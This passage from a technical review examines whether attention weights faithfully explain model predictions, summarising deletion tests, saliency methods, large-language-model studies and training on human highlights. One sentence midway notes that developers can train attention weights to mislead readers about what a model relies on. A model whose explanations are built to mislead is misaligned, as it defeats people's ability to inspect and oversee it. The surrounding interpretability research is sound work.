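*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* applied a version of the 2019 test to small text-generating models. The researchers added a constant to the score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark before the softmax, which raised the attention on those positions by 16% to 24%. This had no effect on how well GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model used earlier text, a mixed effect on OPT-1.3B, and possibly a harmful one on a larger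 LLaMA model. The result agrees with Jain and Wallace's, but the test is mild. In OPT-1.3B, for instance, the average weight on these positions rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131. The researchers also confirmed the increase only for words five positions back, whereas the results that showed no effect were for words 40 to 90 positions back.

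## Deleting what the model attends to

One way to test whether the darkest part of an attention heatmap mattered is to delete it and see whether the classifier still gives the same label. This is more direct than shuffling, which changes every attention weight at once and so can't show whether that part mattered. Serrano and Smith ran tests of this kind in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), independently of Jain and Wallace and at about the same time.

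Their main classifier has two layers of attention. The first combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, and the second combines the sentence vectors into one vector for the document. They trained it to sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and to predict the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews. They tested only the final attention layer, so each weight they tested belongs to a whole sentence, and a document typically had ten or fewer sentences.

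### Erasing one weight

To erase a sentence, Serrano and Smith set its attention weight to zero and rescaled the other weights to sum to 1. Without this rescaling, the combined vector would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never happened during training, and the shrinkage, rather than the missing sentence, might have changed the final layer's output. They left the sentence vectors unchanged. As they point out, this is an easier test than Jain and Wallace's, because the weights only have to identify the vectors that matter to the final layer, whether or not those vectors still represent the text at their positions.

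One experiment compared erasing the sentence with the highest attention weight with separately erasing a random other sentence. Neither erasure changed the label for 84.2% of the IMDb reviews, 87.1% of the Amazon reviews, 87.7% of the Yelp reviews and 89.6% of the Yahoo questions. When only one erasure changed the label, it was usually that of the highest-weight sentence. On Yahoo, only erasing the highest-weight sentence changed the label for 8.7% of questions, and only erasing the random sentence changed it for 1.3%.

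Similarly, erasing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random one, and in most exceptions the two sentences had nearly equal weights. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the two erasures often had very similar effects. Choosing the sentence with the highest weight is therefore better than guessing at random, but the weight is a poor measure of how much the label depended on that sentence.

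Repeated evidence makes these figures hard to interpret. The table shows a made-up review with two complaints and two mild compliments.

| Sentence | Evidence | Original weight | Weight after erasing the first | Weight after erasing the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The acting was terrible. | −3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The plot was dull. | −3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| The music was fine. | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
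| The costumes were fine. | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| *Probability of "positive"* | | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

The weights are a good guide here, since the two complaints are why the classifier outputs "negative". Yet erasing either complaint alone leaves the label unchanged. Serrano and Smith accept that this kind of redundancy explains part of their result, because a Yahoo question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. They were still surprised that a single sentence out of so few mattered so rarely.

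### Erasing until the label changes

To allow for repetition, in their second test they erased several items in order of attention, highest first, and counted how many they had to erase before the label changed. Ideally they would have compared that count with the size of the smallest set that changes the label, but *n* items have 2ⁿ subsets, which is too many to try. They compared it instead with the counts from three other orderings: random, by gradient, and by gradient multiplied by attention weight.

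The gradient here is the rate at which the predicted label's probability changes with an item's attention weight, whereas Jain and Wallace's gradients measured the effect of changes to the input words. In the simple two-label classifier, the weighted sum is Σₜ αₜ(θ · hₜ), so its rate of change with αₜ is θ · hₜ, the item's evidence. Erasing items in order of gradient therefore removes the strongest evidence for the predicted label first, however little attention weight it had.

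Attention did better than the random ordering but often much worse than the other two. Serrano and Smith trained 16 classifiers with encoders. In ten of them, the gradient ordering found a smaller decisive set than attention for more than half the test documents. In all 16, the gradient ordering found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as attention did.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses a heatmap to decide what to delete. It is weaker evidence that attention weights misrepresent what the classifier used for its original prediction, partly because an input can repeat the same evidence. Suppose "terrible" has nearly all the weight, and "dull", which is equally strong evidence for a negative label, has almost none. "Dull" contributed almost nothing to the output, so its low rank is accurate. After "terrible" is deleted, the remaining weights grow to replace its share, and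 "dull" may be enough to keep the label negative. The gradient ordering deletes both words early because it ignores their weights.

The other reason is that a classifier may attend to evidence against its own prediction. Suppose three sentences have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and evidence of 3, −4 and −3. Their contributions are 1.5, −1.2 and −0.6, which add up to −0.3, so the label is "negative". Attention ranks the sentences correctly by the size of their contributions. But erasing the first one removes the only positive evidence, so erasing more sentences can't change the label. The gradient ordering starts with the second sentence, and erasing it changes the label to "positive". Serrano and Smith acknowledge that someone could define importance as influence towards any label, and that they did not test that definition.

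Neither point is a complete defense of attention. Ordering items by gradient times weight takes account of each item's weight, and it usually needed slightly fewer erasures than ordering by the gradient alone. Erasing its first choice also changed the label more often than erasing attention's first choice in all 24 classifiers, including eight without encoders. Erasing the plain gradient's first choice changed the label less often than erasing attention's in 14 of the 24. The plain gradient was better at finding a set of items that together changed the label than at finding a single item that did.

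Serrano and Smith were also struck by how much they had to erase, whatever order they used. Some of their classifiers had a single attention layer over all the words, often hundreds of them, and the label frequently didn't change until they had erased a large fraction. An explanation that makes a reader consider hundreds of words together isn't much use, even if it is accurate.

The encoder was partly responsible. When each word's vector could include information only from the two words on either side, far fewer erasures were needed to change the label, and fewer still with no encoder. Attention then did about as well as the gradient ordering, or better. This agrees with the results for Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder. But removing the recurrent encoder from the classifiers with one attention layer also lowered accuracy, by 3.2 percentage points on Yahoo, 3.7 on IMDb, 4.1 on Yelp and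 6.4 on Amazon.

### One text or two

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* attributes much of the negative evidence to the choice of task. The researchers trained recurrent networks with attention on several kinds of task, then either retrained them with equal weights for every word or shuffled the learned weights at test time. SNLI and MultiNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and bAbI tests whether it can answer questions about very short stories. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, where BLEU measures overlap with human translations.

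| Task | Score with learned attention | Change with equal weights throughout | Change after shuffling at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −5.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI | 61.1 | −26.6 | −27.6 |
| bAbI | 96.1 | −44.4 | −67.8 |
| Multi30k translation (BLEU) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.7 |

The contrast is large, but part of it follows from the design of the networks. In the SNLI network, the final layer receives a weighted average of the vectors from only one sentence. The other sentence can affect the answer only by changing the weights. If the weights are equal, that sentence has no effect, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. This proves that attention is necessary in such a network, but not that the word with the highest weight is the reason for the answer.

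The researchers also asked annotators to judge whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. For each of two tasks, the annotators saw a mix of 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights.

| | IMDb, original | IMDb, shuffled | bAbI, original | bAbI, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top words relevant | 84% | 12% | 98.5% | 22% |
| Prediction correct | 91% | 84% | 98% | 24% |

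Shuffling ruined the heatmaps for both bAbI and IMDb. It also ruined the predictions for bAbI, but most of the IMDb predictions stayed correct. The annotators had approved of 84% of the original IMDb heatmaps, so their approval did not show that the network needed those weights. The researchers conclude that attention does not explain individual predictions. That goes a little too far, because shuffling at test time still lowered scores on the longer reviews by 5 to 8 points. One of their examples suggests another problem, which is that a heatmap does not show which label each word supports. The review called a film great and then added "Too bad it is not available on home video". The highest weights were on "great", "too" and "bad", so the heatmap mixed evidence for both labels.

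The division between tasks did not hold for transformers either. When the researchers shuffled BERT's attention weights, accuracy dropped substantially even on single texts. BERT uses attention to build the vectors as well as to combine them, so shuffling the weights in several layers disrupts everything computed afterwards.

### Methods built to measure importance

Serrano and Smith used gradients only as an alternative ordering to compare with attention. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. They observe that most papers in the dispute aim to identify which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the implied reader of the explanation is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods are designed for this purpose. They usually follow the whole computation from the input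 words to the output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle, after the encoder has combined information from different words.

Bastings and Filippova describe several such methods:

- The gradient, as Jain and Wallace used it, measures the model's *sensitivity* to a word.
- Gradient × input estimates how much the word as it stands contributed. It is ∇f · xᵢ, the gradient of the output f multiplied by the word's input vector xᵢ. A model can be very sensitive to an input that is currently zero and contributes nothing.
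- Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps from a neutral input, such as all zeros, to the real one, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, working backwards until it reaches the words.
- Occlusion covers leave-one-out and similar methods that remove or blank out words.

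The averaging in integrated gradients corrects for outputs that have levelled off. If one word moves the sum inside the sigmoid from 0 to −6, the probability of "positive" falls from 0.5 to 0.002. The sigmoid is almost flat at −6, so gradient × input gives the word a score of only −0.015. Integrated gradients gives it about −0.498, which is the actual change in probability.

The usual defence of attention is convenience. Bastings and Filippova reply that a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. They also find it odd that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients, because if gradients are good enough to be the standard, people could use them directly.

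I think this argument shows that attention shouldn't be the first choice, but it doesn't show that any particular alternative is faithful, and Bastings and Filippova don't endorse one. Deleting "terrible" leaves "the acting was", which is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the deleted word was a reason for the decision. Some saliency methods have given unreliable or unintuitive results. A list of scores also can't show how the words in a phrase like "anything but terrible" act together.

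### Deletion tests on large language models

Language models with billions of parameters have many attention heads in every layer, so their weights are even further from the output than those of a 2019 classifier. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, calculate what each token adds to the output of an attention layer. The contribution of token j is

cⱼ = αⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, vⱼ)

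where αⱼ is its attention weight, vⱼ the vector it supplies, o the layer's combined output, and ‖ ‖ the length of a vector. A token with a weight of 0.6 contributes only −0.012 if its vector is a tenth as long as the output and points slightly against it, with a cosine of −0.2.

Such cases are common because these models put a lot of attention on the first token of a text, whatever it is. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variation in contributions. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone left out the first token, the weight alone explained 44.9%, and weight and direction together explained 83.4%. The first token does affect the output, since the model predicted text worse when they shrank its vector. But its weight does not mean that the model relied on the meaning of that word.

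Those percentages come from comparing attention with a formula that contains it, so the deletion test is more independent evidence. Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by four measures and zeroed the vectors of the top-ranked tokens in every layer of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They left the first token and others like it unchanged. Raw attention was the worst of the four measures at identifying tokens whose removal damaged the model's predictions, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution measure was the best.

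Unlike the earlier work, Huang and Chan (2026) included gradients in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, and attention performed better than that work would suggest. They prompted Llama and Mistral models of similar size to classify reviews and to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage, taken from BoolQ. They then deleted 5% of the tokens at a time, in the order given by each method. A higher score in the table means the answer changed sooner or more often. Value zeroing measures the effect of blanking out each token's vector in turn.

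| Ordering | IMDb (Llama / Mistral) | SST (Llama / Mistral) | BoolQ (Llama / Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.257 / 0.272 | 0.331 / 0.355 | 0.239 / 0.278 |
| Gradient × input | 0.193 / 0.195 | 0.306 / 0.284 | 0.296 / 0.302 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 / 0.173 | 0.282 / 0.301 | 0.285 / 0.281 |
| Value zeroing | 0.262 / 0.242 | 0.346 / 0.349 | 0.249 / 0.258 |
| Random | 0.177 / 0.189 | 0.287 / 0.290 | 0.229 / 0.234 |

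Attention beat both gradient methods on sentiment but lost to them on BoolQ, the reverse of what you would expect from the 2019 contrast between tasks with one text and tasks with two. Integrated gradients did worse than a random order on IMDb, so a method designed to measure importance does not necessarily measure it well.

The ranking also depends on the test. Huang and Chan masked words at random, with probabilities set by each method's scores. They noticed that the standard version of this test favours methods with high scores overall. On IMDb, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention kept 17, so random scores did better at preserving the output. Once Huang and Chan made every method keep the same expected number of words, attention preserved the output better than random scores did. But on SST, masking the words that attention favoured changed the output less than masking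 according to random scores, in both models. The same heatmaps therefore passed one deletion test and failed another. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, attention had the best average score for preserving the output and the second best for changing it.

How researchers combine the layers matters too. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) treat attention weights as connections in an electrical network and score a word by its shortest single route to the answer. A step between positions has a length of 2 divided by the attention weight, so a weight of 0.5 gives a length of 4 and a weight of 0.01 gives 200. Staying at the same position adds between 1 and 2 per layer. They tested the scores by replacing words in short prompts, such as a list of entries like "river: M" followed by a question about one entry.

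The scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the average effect of two random replacements of each word. These effects were noisy, and the two replacements correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71, but Jin and colleagues estimate that a correlation of roughly 0.86 to 0.91 with the average was still attainable. Gradient × input reached 0.18 to 0.33 on the artificial prompts. Attention rollout and attention flow, two popular methods that add up all routes, never exceeded 0.37, because they mostly measure position. In a 28-layer model, a word 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷ routes to the answer, compared with 28 for the previous word.

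This is the best recent evidence that attention can indicate what causes a model's output, though the setting was favourable. The models had at most 4 billion parameters and only had to copy a letter or word from the prompt. Much of the correlation came from the difference between the relevant entry and everything else. Among the remaining words of the artificial prompts, the correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33.

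### When attention and behaviour come apart

Deletion changes the input or blocks part of it. The opposite approach is to shift attention and see whether behaviour changes accordingly. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* found that it mostly didn't. The researchers also tested whether models retrieve a fact less reliably when they attend less to words at the fact's distance. They hid a made-up name in a text along with three decoys and counted how often the model ranked the right name first.

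OPT-1.3B's average attention was 38% lower at 10 tokens back than at 5, and 82% lower at 80. Yet the model ranked the right name first in 36% of trials at 10 tokens and 84% at 80. Distance also changed the spacing between the names, so this comparison is confounded. The researchers rely more on the comparison with LLaMA-1B, which they say is evidence against any link between attention and retrieval. But their figures seem to support a link, since LLaMA-1B's attention fell more steeply, by 90% at 80 tokens, and it did worse, at 58.5%.

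In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared attention and behaviour across models. They deleted one sentence at a time from BoolQ prompts and recorded the change in the log-odds of the answer (the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities). They measured agreement between models with r², the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit to another explains. For pairs of open models, the median r² was 0.90 for average attention and 0.40 for the effects of deletion. Two models can therefore distribute their attention very similarly and still depend on different sentences. Repeated measurements of the deletion effects agreed at 0.91 or better, so noise doesn't explain the gap.

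Chlenski and colleagues also report that one open model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's response to deletion, with a median r² of 0.005. I would put less weight on this figure because their formula compares attention, which is never negative, with a change that can be positive or negative. If two sentences get equal attention and one raises the log-odds by 2 while the other lowers them by 2, the correlation is zero even though attention was high on both of the sentences that mattered. Comparing attention with the *size* of the change would have been a better test of heatmaps, which aren't meant to show direction.

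Outsiders cannot read a closed model's attention weights, but if the provider reveals some output probabilities, they can delete sentences from the prompt and measure how the output changes. Chlenski and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and tried to predict the results using Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model. In the third of prompts where one sentence supported Qwen's answer most strongly, the sentence with the largest effect on Qwen also had the largest effect on GPT-4o 82% of the time. Choosing the sentence by word overlap would have been right 63% of the time. In the other prompts, the prediction from Qwen was right 47% of the time.

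## Attention trained on human highlights

A classifier usually learns its attention weights as a by-product of learning the labels, but a developer can also train the weights directly. If people have marked the sentences that justify each label, the developer can train the classifier to give those sentences the highest weights. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, found that people preferred the resulting highlights to those from ordinary attention. Later experiments suggest, however, that this training often changes the highlights much more than it changes what the classifier relies on.

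### Which highlights people prefer

Strout and colleagues compared two classifiers of film reviews. Both use a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of words, to turn each sentence into a vector. They then multiply each vector by a weight and add up the results. In the ordinary attention classifier, training adjusts the weights only to get the labels right. The other classifier also trains on human highlights, from which it learns to estimate the probability that a person would highlight a given sentence, and it uses that probability as the sentence's weight.

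The dataset has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, averaging 32 sentences. Annotators had highlighted about eight sentences per review in 1,800 of them. Strout and colleagues trained both classifiers on these 1,800 reviews, using the highlights for only one, and tested them on the other 200. The classifier trained on highlights labelled 90.0% correctly, and the ordinary attention classifier 88.5%. A version that added up the sentence vectors without weights labelled 86.0% correctly. The gap between the first two is only three reviews, and accuracy varied between training runs, so it could easily be due to chance.

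Strout and colleagues recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each rater saw the predicted label and two copies of the same review, each highlighting the three sentences with the highest weights in one of the two classifiers. The rater chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or called them equal. Strout and colleagues ignored raters who failed a check question and required at least two of the remaining raters to agree. They used only the 166 reviews that both classifiers had labelled correctly. In a second round, they compared the top three sentences from ordinary attention with three random sentences.

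| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on highlights vs ordinary attention | 43% | 20% | 36% |
| Ordinary attention vs random sentences | 57% | 16% | 27% |

Raters preferred the trained highlights about twice as often as the ordinary ones, and ordinary attention was clearly better than nothing. In a third of the reviews, the two classifiers' top three highlighted sentences had none in common, and they agreed on the top sentence only 18.6% of the time.

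The examples make the raters' preference easy to understand. For one positive review, the top sentence from the classifier trained on highlights was "the performances are absolutely breathtaking". The top sentence from ordinary attention described a character's place in New York society, a plot detail that gives little idea of what the reviewer thought.

### What the raters could judge

Like raters of written explanations, these raters could tell whether a sentence was a good reason to accept a label, but not whether it had affected the classifier's output. The highlights also came from two different classifiers, so both sets could have been accurate. If the ordinary attention classifier had learned that films about high society tend to get good reviews, the plot sentence would be the faithful explanation, like the name Spielberg in the word-count example, and raters would still prefer the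 sentence about the performances.

These classifiers avoid one problem from the earlier experiments. They encode each sentence separately, so a sentence's vector can't contain evidence from its neighbours. The weight also directly scales the sentence's contribution to the prediction, so training on human highlights changed the calculation. But the weight estimates whether a person would highlight the sentence, and the sentence's contribution also depends on the evidence in its vector.

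Strout and colleagues argue that people should judge explanations because explanations are meant to help people, and they say they measured how useful the highlights are for understanding a model's decision. The task didn't quite measure that, because raters never had to predict what a classifier would do with another review or decide whether to trust the classifier. Strout and colleagues also left out the reviews that either classifier got wrong, where understanding the decision would be most useful.

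### Highlights for wrong labels

Strout and colleagues looked informally at the reviews that both classifiers got wrong. The highlights from the classifier trained on human highlights tended to support the wrong label. Ordinary attention produced more highlights that supported the correct label, even though its classifier had output the wrong one. They say the analysis is too small to be conclusive, and their accuracy figures imply it covered only about nine reviews.

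If the pattern is real, someone whose job is to catch the classifier's mistakes might be better off with the highlights that raters liked less. Suppose both classifiers label a favourable review negative. A reader who sees a highlighted complaint about the jokes will probably accept the label, while a reader who sees highlighted praise for the cast has a reason to check it. Yet raters would prefer the complaint, because they were asked which highlights better supported the label. This is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's worry about the judge who sees a convincing explanation of a wrong prediction. Strout and colleagues leave open whether an explanation should offer the best support for a decision or bring it into question.

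The pattern doesn't show which highlights were more faithful. If the classifier trained on highlights got a review wrong because it weighted a complaint heavily, then a highlight on that complaint is faithful, because it marks the cause of the error.

The highlighted praise is harder to interpret. The classifier may have misread it, or the other sentences may have outweighed it, since a classifier can give its highest attention weight to evidence against its own label. If the other sentences outweighed it, the highlight omits everything that produced the label. Deleting sentences and rerunning the classifiers could have shown which happened.

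### Whether the training changes what a model relies on

Most later work adds human highlights to the training of a transformer through a second term in the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_label + λ L_highlight

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises differences between the human highlight and the model's explanation, such as its attention weights, and λ sets how much this term counts. The second term is meant to teach the model to base its predictions on the words that people consider relevant.

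Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether training attention on human highlights makes a model rely on the highlighted words. They trained a transformer on the film-review sentences in SST, using a second loss term to push the attention weights in its top layer towards the highlights. They then checked whether other measures of word importance had also moved towards the highlights, as they should have if the model had come to rely on those words.

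The table shows how well each measure agreed with the human highlights. A score of 100 means every highlighted word ranked above every unhighlighted word, and random scores would give 50. ALTI and DecompX trace each word's contribution through the layers. The last column comes from a stricter experiment, described below.

| Measure of importance | Ordinary training | Top-layer attention trained on highlights | Attention rollout forced to match highlights |
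|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Gradient × input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |
| *F1 on SST test sentences* | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |

Training the top layer's attention on human highlights made it match them far more closely but hardly changed anything else, apart from a slight rise in ALTI. Ferreira and colleagues also measured agreement layer by layer and found that only the top layer had changed. The penalty applied only to that layer's attention weights, after the lower layers had already mixed information between tokens.

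The stricter experiment targeted attention rollout, which takes in every layer, and reduced its mismatch with human highlights almost as far as possible. This time every measure moved towards the highlights, which shows that the other measures can detect a change in reliance when there is one. But the F1 score fell by about three points on SST and by roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points on four sets of reviews from other sources. The model apparently needed some of the words that people had not marked.

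Training the top layer's attention slightly improved the average F1 on reviews from other sources, for example from 91.0 to 93.1 on one set of film reviews. Part of the improvement came from fewer training runs generalising badly. Ferreira and colleagues' results cast doubt on researchers' usual explanation for such gains, that the model has learned to rely on sensible words. The model's reliance on those words barely changed when performance improved, and larger changes in reliance came with worse performance. The study tested only one pretrained model and one task, so the trade-off may be less severe elsewhere.

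In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) looked at more tasks, training the attention of four small transformers on human highlights from six datasets. The training helped BERT recognise arguments about unfamiliar topics, but the results varied with the task and the model. They found no evidence that highlights help most when they are enough on their own to predict the label.

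In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained one attention head in a BERT hate-speech classifier to match the words that annotators marked in abusive posts. The model's score for overlap with these highlights was 0.539, compared with 0.130 for ordinary BERT, and it classified posts about as well.

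They also ran two deletion tests. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, so higher is better. It was 0.417, slightly worse than ordinary attention's 0.447. *Sufficiency* is the drop when only the highlighted words remain, so lower is better, and it improved from 0.057 to −0.013. The highlighted words were therefore enough for the prediction, but the model could also draw on other words.

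Two more findings are reasons to be careful with the overlap score. On a measure that depends only on how attention ranks the words, ordinary BERT did slightly better than the trained version (0.778 against 0.753). Much of the improvement in overlap may therefore come from how sharply the weights separate the words, or from how many words count as highlighted. Eilertsen and colleagues also report that it made little difference which head they trained in layers 6 to 11, which suggests that the chosen head has no special role in the decision. BERT has 144 heads, and this training constrains the attention of only one.

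If the training had stopped the model from using mentions of identity groups as a shortcut, the model should have made fewer errors on posts with such mentions. The evidence is mixed. Its score for distinguishing abusive posts that mention a group from normal posts that don't rose from 0.757 to 0.835. When both the abusive and the normal posts mentioned a group, the score fell from 0.762 to 0.714.

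Overlap can also rise without training on highlights. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) compared classifiers of pathology reports trained on different data. Adding passages that experts had highlighted to the training data increased the overlap between word-level attention and the experts' highlights. Adding more ordinary reports increased it to a similar level, although the highlighted passages increased phrase-level overlap more.

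Developers can also deliberately train attention weights to mislead readers about what a model uses.

### Shortcuts in images and graphs

Researchers can more easily test whether a classifier relies on a shortcut when they plant the shortcut themselves. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained image classifiers to name the item. The shortcut was a clue, such as a coloured square in the corner, that matched the right answer in up to 95% of the training images. At test time, they made the clue random, so a classifier that relied on it would do badly.

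They used the outline of the clothing in two ways. First, they trained the classifier so that its explanations, which were gradients, concentrated on the clothing, much as attention is trained in the text experiments. Second, they trained the classifier on extra images with everything except the clothing blanked out, without any target for the explanations.

Training the explanations increased the share of importance that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it improved accuracy without the clue by at most 1.6 points. Training on the blanked images improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the explanations less. Blanking worked best for clues in a separate part of the image and less well for a colour tint over the whole picture, since blanking the background leaves the tint on the clothing.

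In one case, a combination of the methods improved accuracy and made the explanations focus much more on the clothing, but the explanations did worse in a deletion test. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations had shifted towards the clothing more than the classifier's behaviour had. They also point out that the untrained explanations could be very faithful, because they marked the coloured square the classifier was using.

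They interpret the results using Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it. Agreement with human highlights may be some evidence of good reasoning in a model not trained to agree, but it is much weaker evidence after such training, which can produce the agreement directly.

*Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It studied networks that classify graphs, meaning sets of points joined by links. On one dataset, most of the networks did little better than chance when the shortcut no longer worked, and training their explanations improved their accuracy substantially. One architecture, GraphSAGE, was an exception. Because the gain came on data where the shortcut didn't work, it is good evidence that the training changed what the networks relied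 on. Dembinsky and colleagues also allow that training explanations can be useful if the target reflects the real causes in the data, but people's highlights of a film review are a much less exact guide to what predicts its label.

### Keeping each vector close to its word

Human highlights contain no information about the classifier, so they can't by themselves make its attention weights more faithful. Another approach is to change the classifier so that a high weight on a word means, as readers assume, that the word mattered to the decision. Tutek and Šnajder tried this with the same kind of LSTM that Jain and Wallace used. They argue that training a network to classify does nothing to make it preserve information about individual words.

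One of their remedies is a penalty for letting a word's vector drift away from its embedding, the vector that represents the word before the LSTM adds any context:

L_tying = (δ / T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

Here eₜ is the embedding, hₜ is the LSTM's vector at the same position, T is the number of words, and δ sets the strength of the penalty. Another remedy is to give the network a second task, guessing words hidden at random, as in BERT's pretraining. Attaching the embedding to the LSTM's vector had a much less consistent effect, presumably because that vector still contains the mixed information.

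To see whether the penalty worked, they shuffled the attention weights and measured how much F1 fell. They also passed each word's vector through only the final layer, as if that word had all the attention, and averaged the resulting probabilities of the predicted label. An average near 0.5 means that most words are neutral by themselves.

| Dataset | F1, ordinary / with penalty | Fall after shuffling, ordinary / with penalty | Average probability from one word, ordinary / with penalty |
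|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 / 83.5 | 5.0 / 18.0 | 0.71 / 0.59 |
| AG News | 95.9 / 95.0 | 3.9 / 14.6 | 0.89 / 0.62 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 / 91.4 | 14.1 / 43.2 | 0.81 / 0.58 |
| IMDb | 88.3 / 87.1 | 13.4 / 43.3 | 0.63 / 0.53 |
| Anemia | 92.4 / 91.3 | 22.4 / 27.6 | 0.57 / 0.53 |

The last column is direct evidence for the mixed-evidence explanation of Jain and Wallace's results. In the ordinary AG News classifier, the vector of an average word alone gave the predicted label a probability of 0.89, so it hardly mattered where the attention went. With the penalty, fewer words could support the prediction on their own, and moving the attention damaged the predictions much more. The penalty lowered F1 by about one point or less on most of the datasets.

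This improves both things a heatmap depends on, since the weights affect the output more and each vector has more to do with its own word. It still doesn't prove that the word with the highest weight mattered most. Tutek and Šnajder define relevant words as those a human reader would consider relevant to the task, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Their tests don't depend on that definition, however. They say the method is "by no means foolproof".

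The penalty's effect also seems to weaken in deeper networks. In a preliminary experiment on IMDb with three LSTM layers, shuffling lowered the score of the network with the penalty by 21.3 points and that of the ordinary network by only 1.4. The penalty still helped, but less than it had with one layer. Its effect is probably limited, because a network needs some context in its vectors to handle phrases like "anything but terrible".

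### Giving each word a score of its own

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the encoder alone and added a second number for each word. Like the parameters of a word-count classifier, this number depends only on the word and is the same in every text. The combined vector becomes

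c = Σₜ αₜ sₜ hₜ

where αₜ is the attention weight and sₜ the new score. In the simplest version, the classifier learns one parameter for each word in its vocabulary, multiplies the word's embedding by it and adds up the elements of the result to get sₜ.

They tried this with five encoders and five datasets, and it had little effect on classification performance. To test the explanations, they deleted words until the label changed, following the importance orderings that Serrano and Smith had compared. The table gives the average percentage of words they had to delete, so lower is better. The last encoder in the table processes each word separately.

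| Encoder | Attention alone, without / with scores | Attention × gradient, without / with scores |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59 / 46 | 52 / 29 |
| LSTM | 56 / 48 | 44 / 20 |
| Convolutional | 45 / 47 | 27 / 16 |
| Word by word | 41 / 43 | 17 / 15 |

The scores made a large difference to attention multiplied by its gradient, especially with encoders that mix words together. They did much less for attention alone, which is what a heatmap shows. When Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted only the word with the highest attention weight, the LSTM's label changed less often with the scores (4.8% of texts) than without them (6.2%).

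This may be because a word now contributes αₜ × sₜ × (θ · hₜ) to the weighted sum, so its attention weight determines less of its contribution than before. If "was" has a weight of 0.4 and a score of 0.1, while "terrible" has a weight of 0.2 and a score of 5, then "was" is darker in the heatmap, but "terrible" counts 25 times as much before multiplying by θ · hₜ. The gradient with respect to αₜ is sₜ × (θ · hₜ), which includes the score, so multiplying it by the weight gives the whole contribution.

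Part of the improvement probably comes from changes in the classifiers rather than from better explanations. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that other methods, including integrated gradients, also needed fewer deletions in most cases once the classifier had the scores, which suggests that the labels had become easier to change. This also complicates their claim to outperform those methods, because the main comparison gave the scores only to the classifiers with attention-based explanations.

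### Training attention to pass the tests

Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024), in *IvRA*, trained attention directly on the tests of faithfulness. Their method learns to combine the attention of a transformer's layers and heads into one score per word, and rewards scores that do well on comprehensiveness or sufficiency. On IMDb, comprehensiveness rose from 0.115 for average attention to 0.323, and sufficiency improved from 0.157 to 0.040. Training for comprehensiveness lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 93.1%, and training for sufficiency lowered it by 0.2 points.

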